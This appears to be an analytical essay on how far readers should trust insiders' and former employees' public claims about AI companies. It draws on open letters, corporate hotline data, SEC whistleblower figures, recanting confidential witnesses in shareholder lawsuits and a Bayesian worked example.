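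The drafters may not be independent of the companies either. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as the organizers of *Pacing the Frontier*. But according to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so an OpenAI employee who signed it was agreeing with management.

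Signing the letter put Meta employees at odds with their chief executive. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published his objections to the letter's approach on the same day, while his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it. Employees have little reason to contradict their chief executive in public unless they believe what they sign, so each of the 62 signatures from Meta is better evidence of sincere belief than one from Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed.

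Some people also signed more than one letter. Nanda signed *A Right to Warn* and *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. Evan Hubinger and Coxon both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Hubinger publicly backed Coxon in September. Adding up the signatures on several letters, or counting Hubinger's reply as support from an additional person, would overstate how many people hold these views.

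Some people sign because others are signing. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands for unrestricted use of AI. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly hoped that *Pacing the Frontier* would create "common knowledge". This is a sensible reason to sign, but it means each signature partly reflects the ones before it.

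### What a participation rate can tell

The number of signatures on a letter means little without the number of people who could have signed. Andrew Trask, quoted by Thezvi, divided each company's first-day signers of *Pacing the Frontier* by the number of staff LinkedIn listed for that company. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

These rates are rough. LinkedIn counts depend on what people put in their profiles, and the DeepMind figure is too high because the Google signers included people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business. If the signers meant what they signed, the rates give a minimum level of support. The 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the letter on its first day and others may have agreed but disliked signing petitions.

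Anthropic's signing rate was about three times OpenAI's, and company endorsement doesn't easily explain the gap because both companies had endorsed the letter. Anthropic's staff may worry more about AI, but the organizers may also have had more friends there, or employees may have followed their chief executive and several co-founders in signing. Privately asking a random sample of each company's staff the same question would avoid some of these problems.

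A very high signing rate, like OpenAI's 97% in 2023, leaves little doubt about what the staff wanted. Four current OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn*, equal to about 0.5% of the 770 people who had worked there seven months earlier. Their signatures show that some current employees shared the former employees' concerns, but not how many did.

### What current staff add

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, and companies can say they have since fixed the problem. Current employees can respond to that claim and are harder to portray as resentful. But working at a company does not mean having seen the project in question. This was true of the Google staff who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven.

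Current employees also have more to lose, and many hide their names when they oppose what their employer is doing or might do. Engadget reported that about half of the more than 450 signers of the February 2026 letter were anonymous, though the organizers had verified that all of them were current employees. The share was 24% for *Pacing the Frontier*, which two of the largest employers endorsed. Readers can know from verification that an anonymous signer works at Google, but not whether that person trains models or sells advertising, so they cannot judge what the signer was in a position to see.

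Current employees take a risk when they criticize their company, so their criticism, such as Hubinger's, is more believable than their support for its leaders. This is especially true when they are about to sell shares, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023.

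## What large samples of insider reports show

Nobody counts the accounts that came to nothing, so the famous ones may be unusually accurate or unusually inaccurate. Company hotlines, government tip offices and shareholder lawsuits produce far more insider reports, including many that fail. Most of these reports concern ordinary workplace misconduct or financial fraud, so the results apply only partly to former tech employees who speak in public.

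### Company hotlines

Many companies run a hotline, by phone or online, where people can report suspected misconduct for the company to investigate. The hotline's substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that the investigator judged to be supported.

Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University studied more than 2 million reports that people made to over 1,000 publicly traded US companies between 2004 and 2017. NAVEX, which sells hotline software, gave them access to the reports. In secondhand reports, the reporter passes on what someone else saw or experienced. Management was 47.7% more likely to substantiate these than firsthand ones, they write in their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*

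That 47.7% is a relative increase, so if companies substantiated 40% of firsthand reports, the rate for secondhand reports would be 59%, not 88%. Statisticians often express such results as odds, and if this figure refers to odds, the secondhand rate would be about 50%.

Stubben and Welch suggest two main reasons for the gap. First, people who took part in misconduct fear punishment and those who saw it fear retaliation, so the only person willing to report a serious problem may be someone further away. Second, employees file more trivial complaints on their own behalf than on other people's. A man might report a colleague for moving his stapler, but a third colleague is less likely to bother. Welch calls this a self-filtering process in Whistleblower Network News' *Study* (2019).

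The gap mostly reflects which reports people decide to file. Neither reason for it implies that hearsay is more accurate than observation, and Stubben and Welch write that firsthand reports usually contain more information and are presumably more accurate.

They also found that companies with more secondhand reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines. Management may have used the reports to fix problems early. But well-run companies might both encourage reporting and break fewer laws, so the reports may not have prevented any lawsuits or fines.

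The study's main weakness is that management decides which reports to substantiate. Managers may hesitate to confirm a report about a senior colleague or a profitable practice. Let *p* be the share of reports that are true, *d* the chance that investigators substantiate a true report and *f* the chance that they substantiate a false one. The substantiation rate is then *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If that rate is 44%, the share of true reports could be 32% (with *d* = 95% and *f* = 20%) or 87% (with *d* = 50% and *f* = 5%).

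#### Named and anonymous reporters

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization substantiated 44% of its reports, down from 46% a year earlier. The median was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous reports.

NAVEX counts a partly correct report as substantiated and leaves out cases that investigators closed for insufficient information. If a company closes 30 of 100 reports for that reason and substantiates 44% of the other 70, it has substantiated about 31 of the 100.

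This rule probably affects anonymous reports most. An investigator cannot call an anonymous reporter with questions, and at the median organization only 31% of these reporters returned to the system to follow up. Some reports that companies judged unsupported may have been true but impossible to pursue. The gap between 50% and 34% is therefore poor evidence that anonymous reporters are less honest.

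Rates range from 8% to 83% across organizations, even after excluding the top and bottom tenths. Employees' honesty is unlikely to vary that much between workplaces, so much of the spread must come from what people report, how companies investigate and how few reports some companies receive.

The subject of the report matters too, as these rates for all reports in the 2025 data show:

| Subject of the report | Share substantiated |
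|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Reports about privacy and product safety are the closest to what former technology employees talk about, and investigators confirm a high share of them. But a privacy report may concern one misaddressed email, which an investigator can confirm by reading it. Attaullah Baig's claim that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data would take far more work to check and, if confirmed, would do the company much more damage. Confirmation rates are lowest for discrimination and retaliation, where the investigator has to decide why a manager acted. The same difficulty leaves most judgment claims in public accounts unresolved.

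The finding about secondhand reports applies to several public accounts. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times what some OpenAI employees believed about Microsoft's test in India, and Microsoft later admitted the test. Microsoft could check the claim, so the fact that it was secondhand was no reason to dismiss it. But the self-filtering that Welch describes may work less well outside a hotline, because a former employee with a grievance has a reason to pass on rumors about other people's projects if they make the company look bad.

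### Tips and complaints to government

The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The number of recipients was about 0.2% of the number of tips, but tips that don't lead to an award aren't necessarily false.

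Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. Excluding those would nearly double the ratio of awards to tips without making anyone else's tips more accurate. Most of the awards are also for tips from earlier years, because the SEC pays only after a case has succeeded. Tipsters described only 11% of tips as being about company disclosures and finances. More than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offerings, which an outsider can often report as easily as an employee.

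An award also depends on much more than whether the tip is accurate. The tip must be voluntary and original, and it must lead to a case with penalties of more than $1 million, so an accurate tip about a small fraud earns nothing. The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025. It often denies awards because its staff never used the information or because the person did not submit it as the law requires. One whistleblower who saved investigators considerable time received no payment because the agency had not collected any money from the defendants.

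SEC whistleblower awards don't measure how accurate tips are, because they have changed more sharply than accuracy plausibly could. The SEC awarded $255 million in one year (Outten & Golden, 2026, *A Year of Change, A Year in Review*) and three-quarters less the next. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). By August, payouts were running slightly above the previous year's, but the average award was at a historic low (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*).

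Outcomes of retaliation complaints are no better as a measure of accuracy, because officials decide whether an employer punished a worker for a protected report. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a mistaken worker can still win if they reasonably believed the company was breaking one of the laws the act covers. Workers can also lose despite giving an accurate warning, either because they missed the filing deadline or because the subject falls outside the act. The judge dismissed Baig's suit partly for the second reason.

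Companies' own investigations of retaliation have the same limits. They substantiated 16% of retaliation reports in 2025, the lowest rate for any subject NAVEX lists, but an employee whose retaliation complaint is unproven may still have given an accurate warning about a product.

### Former employees in shareholder lawsuits

Shareholder lawsuits are a harder test of insiders' accounts, because the company's lawyers can sometimes question the insider under oath. A confidential witness is an unnamed person, often a former employee, whose statements support such a lawsuit.

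These witnesses became common because of a 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Mark (2014), in *Recanting Confidential Witnesses in Securities Litigation*, explains that shareholders' complaints must state specific facts that strongly suggest executives meant to deceive investors, but shareholders usually cannot demand company documents until a judge has let the case proceed. Former employees are often the only other source of such facts. Technology companies face many of these suits, and Bloomberg Government's *Negating Former Employees' Confidential Witness Testimony* (2025) notes that companies are sued this way when layoffs coincide with a fall in the share price.

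*When Employees Speak Up* (Chen, Wang and Zheng, 2026) examined 1,447 shareholder lawsuits filed between 2002 and 2022 and found employee witnesses in 657 of them, or 45%. The witnesses' jobs tended to match the accusations, so many were well placed to know about the alleged misconduct. For example, accountants were more likely to appear in cases about accounting violations, and salespeople in cases about fictitious sales.

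Suits with employee witnesses lasted longer and were more likely to settle. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the witnesses were effective, but a settlement does not show that their statements were true. Employee witnesses were also more common at companies that employees rated poorly on Glassdoor. Unhappy employees may be more likely to exaggerate, but they also have more to report if the company is badly run.

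When a witness later disowns a statement in the complaint, someone may have invented it, a lawyer may have reworded it, or the witness may be backing away from something they did say. It can be hard to tell which of these happened, as three cases show.

#### An invented insider at Boeing

In 2009 Boeing said its new 787 Dreamliner would fly in June, then canceled the flight because wing tests had exposed a problem. Shareholders sued, arguing that executives had known about the problem earlier. Their lawyers cited a confidential witness, whom they described as a senior Boeing engineer with direct access to the test files, including messages that warned the executives.

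The witness, Bishnujee Singh, had never worked for Boeing. In *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. The Boeing Company*, the appeals judge Posner (2013) recounted that Singh had worked for a contractor and had denied under oath almost everything the lawyers' investigator had reported. Singh testified that he had worked on a later model of the plane and had never had access to the messages. The lead engineer on that model swore that Boeing restricted the test results to people who needed them and that Singh did not need them.

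None of the shareholders' lawyers had spoken to Singh before they filed the complaint describing him. Their investigator had told them she couldn't verify his account, and the managers he named didn't match what she could learn about Boeing's chain of command. A district court later held that the lawyers had failed to investigate before filing, according to an abstract of *City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. The Boeing Company* (2015) in West's Federal Rules Decisions.

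Nobody established who had made up the senior engineer. ABA Journal's *Robbins Geller's Suit Is Tossed After Its Insider Source Disavows Claims* reported that Singh told a defense lawyer the investigators had demanded he admit to seeing documents he had never seen. The shareholders said Singh had lied under oath to keep Boeing's good opinion. Posner asked why he would not have cared about that when he talked to the investigator. Mark reasonably answers that Boeing did not yet know Singh was a source.

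The evidence contradicts the claim that the witness was a Boeing engineer. But the wings did have a problem, and Singh's denials do not show when the executives learned how serious it was.

#### Lawyers' wording at Millennial Media

In 2015 a federal judge in New York examined how lawyers had used 11 confidential witnesses in a complaint against Millennial Media, a digital advertising company. The lawyers had spoken to only one of the 11 before filing it. They took the other witnesses' statements from investigators' memos about unrecorded phone calls and did not check the wording with any of the 11.

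After the judge asked questions, the lawyers managed to reach nine of the witnesses. Four said that the complaint misquoted them, took their words out of context or had them vouching for things they did not know. Two of those four were still willing to serve as witnesses if the complaint was corrected. Millennial Media's lawyers produced objections from two more witnesses, though witnesses have reasons to agree with a former employer's lawyers.

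One witness, a former product manager, took the investigator's call after drinking at a happy hour. According to the complaint, he called the company's use of spreadsheets to track advertising revenue an "absolute joke". He replied in writing that he had never seen a spreadsheet serve as the official record of revenue, and that only the accounting department could say how the accounts worked. He wrote that much of what he had told the investigator was "extremely loose or exaggerated", and that he would have kept to facts if he had known it would end up in a lawsuit.

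His explanation applies to interviews in general. People talk more loosely when they don't expect to be quoted, and a writer can then make a guess look like an observation. Someone who writes their own resignation letter or memo, as Sophie Zhang did at Facebook, avoids much of this problem. Journalists can reintroduce it when they summarize the text. AFP, for example, attributed a broader objection to Caitlin Kalinowski than its quotations supported.

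#### Sworn denials at Lockheed Martin

Shareholders of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin also relied on confidential witnesses in a suit about the company's 2009 results. Once Lockheed learned their names and questioned them, it argued that several had recanted. The judge, Jed Rakoff, ordered five of the witnesses and the shareholders' investigator to testify before him in October 2012.

Phone records contradicted two witnesses in *City of Pontiac General Employees' Retirement System v. Lockheed Martin Corp* (Rakoff, 2013). Ken Asbury, a former president of one of the division's segments, had sworn that he and the investigator talked for only five minutes about nothing of substance. The records showed two calls, one of them at least 50 minutes long. Pamela Hawn remembered a call of three or four minutes that had lasted almost 65, and said she had "blocked it out". A third witness denied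 making the key statements, but Lockheed's own lawyer had notes of the witness saying that, if asked about such matters in court, he would answer "I don't know" or say nothing.

The other two confirmed the substance of what the complaint attributed to them, although they said the short extracts missed some nuances. The judge concluded that the investigator's report was accurate in all material respects. The lawyers had introduced the only clearly inaccurate statement he found. According to the investigator's notes, Hawn had guessed that the top executives probably received certain information, but the complaint presented this as something she knew.

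Rakoff (2014) later said in *Confidential Informants and Securities Class Actions* that the witnesses who lied had feared retaliation. He also said that five of six witnesses had denied or recanted their statements. That is hard to reconcile with his finding that two of the five witnesses at the hearing supported the complaint, unless those two had wavered earlier.

The phone records and the two confirming witnesses are good evidence that the other witnesses had talked at length and later backed away from their statements, but not that their original statements about Lockheed were true. AP's *Lockheed Martin to pay $19.5M to settle lawsuit* (2013) reported that the company settled that year while denying that it had misled investors, so no jury decided whether the statements were true.

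#### How common recanting is

Nobody has measured how often confidential witnesses recant. Mark reports that some lawyers and commentators consider it common, but his review of court decisions suggests that true recantations are rarer than they claim. In a case against the medical device company Medtronic, 13 witnesses signed declarations about how the complaint had used their statements, and the judge found the differences "mostly innocuous". In a case against BankAtlantic, the court found no basis for saying that the allegations attributed to five of the six witnesses were unsupported.

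Other cases went worse for the shareholders. Five of nine witnesses against the finance company Dynex Capital denied making the statements the complaint attributed to them, and a sixth could not remember making them. The shareholders' lawyers had interview notes that did not contradict their account, and the court thought it plausible that some witnesses had changed their stories to please their former employer or because defense lawyers had pressed them. In a case against SunTrust Banks, the judge accepted a witness's denials and dismissed the suit.

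These decisions don't show how often confidential witnesses recant. A company usually gets to question a witness only if the suit survives a motion to dismiss and does not settle first. Even then, a judge has reason to write about the testimony only if the two sides dispute it. Most confidential witnesses are probably never questioned this way, and the accuracy of their accounts is unknown.

### Where the designs agree and where they clash

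The hotline figures and the lawsuits both suggest that insiders are more reliable about what they could see than about what other people knew or intended. Companies substantiate most reports about privacy and product safety but few about retaliation. In the Boeing and Lockheed cases, the weakest statements concerned what top executives knew. A former engineer's description of a missing safety test therefore deserves more confidence than the engineer's explanation of why the chief executive skipped it.

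Stubben and Welch found that companies confirm secondhand reports more often than firsthand reports, while the product manager at Millennial Media went wrong by talking about another department's work. These results differ because people used the information differently. A hotline report starts an investigation by people who can open the company's records, but the lawyers at Millennial Media treated a loose remark as if someone had already checked it. Readers of a public account are usually closer to the lawyers' position, since they can't open the records either.

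The effect of anonymity on reliability is harder to judge. Companies substantiate a larger share of reports from people who give their names, but three of the Lockheed witnesses were more truthful about their conversations before the company knew who they were. Anonymous sources face few consequences for being careless or for being honest, and judges disagree about which matters more. Posner wrote that allegations from unnamed sources "require a heavy discount", because the sources may be ill-informed, spiteful or nonexistent. Rakoff saw no reason to discount them automatically at the start of a case. He accepted that former employees often have a strong motive to exaggerate, but thought that they also have motives to recant and that a judge should hear them testify before deciding.

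His hearing also shows that sworn statements are not always more reliable than unsworn ones. At Lockheed, the investigator's unsworn notes were more accurate than several witnesses' testimony. So when a former employee withdraws an accusation under oath, the withdrawal needs checking against phone records, messages and other witnesses, just as the accusation did.

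## Who leaves, who speaks and who gets heard

A former employee's claim reaches newspaper readers only after that person has left the company, decided to speak and attracted attention. The people who take each of these steps differ from those who don't.

Whether true claims are more likely than false ones to become well known, and by how much, depends on who leaves, who speaks and who gets press coverage. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at these three steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with a true claim are 1.5 times as likely to leave as people with a false one, half as likely to speak once they leave because they have more to lose, and four times as likely to get press coverage if they speak. True claims are then three times as likely to become well known (1.5 × 0.5 × 4). Because a bias at one step can cancel a bias at another, showing that former employees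 are resentful or that journalists like documents isn't enough to establish whether well-known claims are more likely to be true.

Nobody has measured these ratios for technology companies. Research on people who quit and on whistleblowers gives some idea of the direction in which leaving, speaking out and being heard each skew the public accounts.

### Leavers and stayers

People who resign often give their employer a milder explanation than they give later. In 1969 Lefkowitz and Katz compared people's exit interviews with their answers to later questionnaires and found only weak agreement. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, by König, Richter and Isak, reviews this study and several later ones with similar results. Departing employees tended to hold back their opinions and offer socially acceptable reasons, perhaps because they wanted a good reference or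 might want to return.

Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, measured how much criticism was missing from one employer's official records. He sent questionnaires to people who left a university in 1987 and to their supervisors, 3 to 15 months after the departures. For 278 departures, he had the personnel file, the supervisor's explanation and the leaver's own. The table shows some of the reasons as a share of all reasons from each source.

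| Reason for leaving | Personnel files | Supervisors | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wages or career opportunity | 30.7% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Dissatisfied with supervisor | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Inadequate performance | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

One file listed a supervisor as the reason for leaving, while about 44 leavers blamed theirs. The leavers may not have hidden all of this when they resigned, because supervisors filled in the forms, which had room for only one reason and required a written explanation for complaints about supervision. But supervisors were no more forthcoming on the questionnaire, where they could write what they liked. Leavers rarely mentioned their own poor performance, so both sides tended to leave out reasons that reflected badly on them.

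The reasons in the files fully matched those the leavers gave in only 36.9% of cases, partly because a full match was impossible when a leaver gave two reasons. Campion had no independent way to tell whose explanation was right, and some leavers may have reinterpreted their departure in the months afterward. Still, a friendly farewell message is poor evidence that someone had no complaints, and a harsher account a year later does not mean the person changed their story. Caitlin Kalinowski objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract and expressed "deep respect" for its chief executive in the same announcement.

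How a company treats people on their way out may also affect how much they criticize it. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job, 67 of whom had had an exit interview, usually with their direct supervisor. On average, those who had an interview had complained less about the employer than those who didn't (2.03 against 2.30 on a five-point scale) and felt more attached to it (2.93 against 2.37).

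The interviews did not necessarily cause these differences. Of the people who had resigned courteously, 46% got an interview, compared with 21% of those who had left angrily, abruptly or without explanation. Many of those interviewed may therefore have already been on good terms with the company. If the interviews do help, two companies with identical practices could face different amounts of public criticism because one is more gracious about resignations.

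Leavers' complaints are also weak evidence of why people leave unless they are compared with the views of those who stayed. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) compared exit interviews at a hospital with a study that followed both the nurses who resigned and those who remained. The exit interviews alone gave an oversimplified and misleading picture of the causes because they included no one who had stayed. If 60% of both groups complained of understaffing, the hospital might well be understaffed, but this would not explain why some nurses left and others stayed. Similarly, a former engineer's complaint about rushed safety testing may be accurate even if most of their colleagues share it and have chosen to stay.

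#### Employer reviews by current and former staff

Green, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns*, compared current and former staff on a much larger scale, using more than a million anonymous employee reviews posted on the website Glassdoor between 2008 and 2016. Each quarter they ranked companies by the change in their average rating, then compared the stock returns of the top and bottom fifths over the next three months. If employees' ratings reflect something investors don't know yet, companies with improving ratings should have higher returns.

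Companies whose ratings from current staff had improved most earned returns 0.88% a month higher than those whose ratings had declined most, after adjusting for standard risk factors. When the ratings came from former staff, the gap was 0.28% and not statistically significant. Green and colleagues had expected this, because current employees see new developments sooner. They also found that ratings of senior management predicted returns better than ratings in the other categories, while ratings of work-life balance did not predict returns.

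A significant result for one group but not the other does not show that the two groups differ significantly. Judging by the published test statistics, the margins of error are so wide that chance could easily produce a gap of 0.60 percentage points between the groups, at least if their estimates are independent. *Two Essays on Firm Value and Hedge Funds' Activism Impact* (Lou, 2022) also used Glassdoor data and found the opposite overall pattern, with companies whose ratings were falling doing better than those whose ratings were rising.

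Stock returns are also an indirect test of accuracy. A former employee may accurately describe a failure from three years ago without affecting the share price, because investors already know about the failure. The result is more relevant to claims about what a company is doing now, which former employees can no longer observe directly.

Glassdoor reviews come from a wider range of people than public criticism does. The site encourages new users to review an employer by restricting what they can read until they do, which draws in people who would not otherwise have bothered. Contented former employees have no similar incentive to write an open letter. The most common overall rating on Glassdoor was three stars out of five, although the most common rating for senior management was one star.

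Employees may also be more informative when they are pessimistic. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2019) found that employees' forecasts of their companies' prospects on a social media platform predicted bad news more strongly than good news. Leaving tilts public accounts toward criticism, but this does not by itself make them less accurate.

### The people who speak

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what moves people to report wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group in Washington. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports and recording details of the person, the organization and the outcome. When they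 couldn't find an answer for some cases, they gave a range, counting all the missing answers as no for the lower end and as yes for the upper end.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) appeared to have a moral motive, at least 10 (33%) had a grudge, and 8 (27%) had a financial motive. At least six must therefore have had both a moral motive and a grudge. Proving that a former employee is bitter does not show that they are indifferent to the wrongdoing, and neither motive settles whether their claim is true.

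Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. These risks should discourage people with only a weak suspicion or a trivial complaint. But they also discourage people who know a great deal and have a senior job to lose, so it isn't clear whether the risks make the average public claim more accurate.

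At least 77% reported while they still worked for the organization. Half reported internally first, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside. A departing employee's account may therefore come at the end of a long dispute, and the earlier stages can leave useful records. A dated internal warning shows that the employee did not make up the claim after being fired. Attaullah Baig, for instance, says he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about WhatsApp's security more than a year before Meta dismissed him.

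#### What a sample of famous successes leaves out

Beri and Baker point out that all 30 whistleblowers reported successfully. The lists leave out people nobody believed, people who were wrong and people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. The sample therefore can't show how often whistleblowers are right, or whether moral motives distinguish those who speak from those who don't. Someone who sincerely misunderstands a company's accounts may be as morally motivated as someone who uncovers a fraud.

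Choosing famous cases affects the other figures too. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute mainly to how they found their cases, since a named person makes a better news story. They also suggest that many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan carefully. The bias could raise the retaliation figure, because retaliation can make a case famous, or lower it, because retaliation can frighten people into giving up before anyone hears of them.

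Journalists and whistleblowers both have reasons to describe whistleblowers' motives as noble, especially once events have proved the whistleblower right. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several points of view and asking what each person stood to gain. They found a moral motive in 26 of 30 cases and marked the other four as unclear. Even without any bias, that result in a random sample would be compatible with a true share of about 70% to 96%.

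### The people who get noticed

In an article carried by This Is Tucson, computer scientist Francine Berman and sociologist Jennifer Lundquist write that most people who report wrongdoing do so confidentially or anonymously, so public whistleblowers are only a small part of the total. They try to explain why so many prominent technology whistleblowers, including Frances Haugen and Timnit Gebru, are women, when women hold only about 25% of the technical jobs at the five largest technology companies.

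Surveys that ask people what they would do about wrongdoing provide no conclusive evidence of a difference between men and women. Women seem more willing than men to report when they can do so confidentially, perhaps because they face more reprisals. That would make them less common among people who speak publicly, not more. Berman and Lundquist suggest that people who feel excluded at work may also feel less obliged to stay silent. Alternatively, men may speak out just as often but get less press coverage.

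If outsiders within a company are more willing to speak, public accounts will be less accurate, because people whom managers exclude from decisions see less of how those decisions are made. They may still be excellent witnesses to their own work, but their claims about executives' reasons need more checking.

News value also biases which accounts get heard. Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned, but Mills called his departure "particularly striking" because people regarded the company as unusually cautious. Surprise is a sensible reason to print a story, but it also gives readers reason to be careful, since a surprising claim conflicts with what people already have grounds to believe. Reporters can offset this bias by asking for documents or a second witness before they publish, but a social media post can reach millions of people without either.

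### What each side stands to gain

A fired employee may want revenge or a way to explain the dismissal to future employers. Peiter Zatko, Sophie Zhang and Baig all spoke after their companies had fired them. Someone with a book contract has an incentive to tell a vivid story, so it is useful to compare a memoir with what its writer said before there was a book to sell. If the most damaging scene appears only in the book, it needs evidence from another source.

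Political ties can affect what a speaker notices and who listens. Zach Vorhies gave his Google files to Project Veritas, a conservative group that was already looking for evidence of bias against conservatives. This did not make the files less authentic, but neither he nor the group had much reason to look for an innocent explanation for their contents.

Former insiders who join a competitor or start their own company have a lasting reason to attack their old employer. When co-founder Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the company argued that he wanted to undercut its growth and help his rival company, xAI, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. KTVU's *Live updates* adds that OpenAI's lawyers said Musk took no action until OpenAI had become a successful competitor to xAI.

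Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that up to $134 billion go to OpenAI's charitable arm instead of to him, Local News Matters reported. But he also asked the judge to remove Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which could have helped xAI no matter who received the money. His interest is a good reason to check whether his lawyers left out helpful context, but it doesn't make the sworn testimony of other former insiders false.

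#### Coxon's shares and Achiam's

Shares give employees who stay a financial interest in the company, which is easier to measure than a former employee's grudge. Joshua Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, worked on safety research and is now its "chief futurist". In May 2026 he gave the jury broadly supportive testimony, saying that the company was deeply committed to safety and that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard. Under cross-examination by one of Musk's lawyers, he confirmed that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million.

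The American Bazaar also reported that Achiam's stake was worth more than $10 million, but Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, wrote that he had millions of dollars in shares and had sold others for more than $10 million. The difference affects his incentives, because he can lose money only on the shares he still holds. If he holds $10 million in shares, an accusation that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost him $500,000.

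Achiam has challenged a powerful person over safety before. He testified that at a 2018 staff meeting, in front of 50 or 60 colleagues, he told Musk that racing to build human-level AI was unsafe, and that Musk called him a jackass. Musk testified that he had never called anyone a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy for standing up to Musk. The story suggests that Achiam cares about safety. But Musk was announcing his departure from OpenAI's board that day, so challenging him was less risky than criticizing OpenAI's current leaders would be.

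Coxon's position was almost the reverse. He told Mills that Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any equity vests, and that he left two months short. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the shares is evidence that he was sincere and wasn't calling Anthropic's technology dangerous to advertise it, but it doesn't make his predictions more likely to be right.

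He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Criticizing OpenAI could lower the value of those shares, while criticizing Anthropic, a competitor, could raise it. He accused both companies, so the shares do not explain what he said. Neither the size of his remaining stake nor the value of what he gave up is public, so his sacrifice can't be compared with what Achiam stands to lose.

Mills notes that other AI researchers have resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. They give up less by leaving, but they know more about the company. If they keep the shares, they also lose money when people believe their criticism. Those who stay can have enormous financial interests in the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* describes Musk's lawyers challenging Brockman, who was also defending the company's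 conduct.

With such sums at stake, an employee's silence about a company's faults is as weak as evidence as his praise.

### How far one account should change a reader's mind

We can combine the chances that departing employees will speak publicly to estimate how much weight a single account deserves. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. If it has a particular bad practice, 40 of them know about it, and each of those 40 has a 2% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If the company does not have the practice, each employee has a 0.01% chance of wrongly alleging it, through malice or misunderstanding. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

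An account is therefore about 5.8 times as likely if the practice exists as if it doesn't (55.4% / 9.5%). Under Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, the account multiplies the odds that the practice exists by that number. If a reader had thought there was a 20% chance of the practice, the odds were 1 to 4, or 0.25. One account raises them to about 1.46, a probability of 59%, which is still far from proof.

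The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row in the table changes only what it describes and keeps the other numbers from the original example.

| Assumption | Chance of an account if the practice exists | Chance if it does not | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 55% | 9.5% | 5.8 | 59% |
| 10,000 employees, of whom 40 know | 55% | 63% | 0.88 | 18% |
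| False allegations are a tenth as likely | 55% | 1.0% | 56 | 93% |
| The 40 who know are a quarter as likely to speak | 18% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 32% |
| Everyone is a quarter as likely to speak | 18% | 2.5% | 7.4 | 65% |

At a company with 10,000 employees, someone will probably make a given allegation even if it is false, so the existence of an account is little evidence for it, and the account's content matters far more. An employee who names the meeting, the people present and the document they discussed is much less likely to be mistaken or lying than one who says only that the company hides problems. If such detail makes a false account ten times rarer, the probability that the allegation is true rises from 59% to 93%.

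The last two rows concern what people could lose by speaking. If the people who know about the practice are senior employees with valuable shares, they may keep quiet while less informed people go on talking, which makes the accounts that reach the public less reliable. If informed and uninformed people have equally much to lose, public accounts become rarer but no less reliable.

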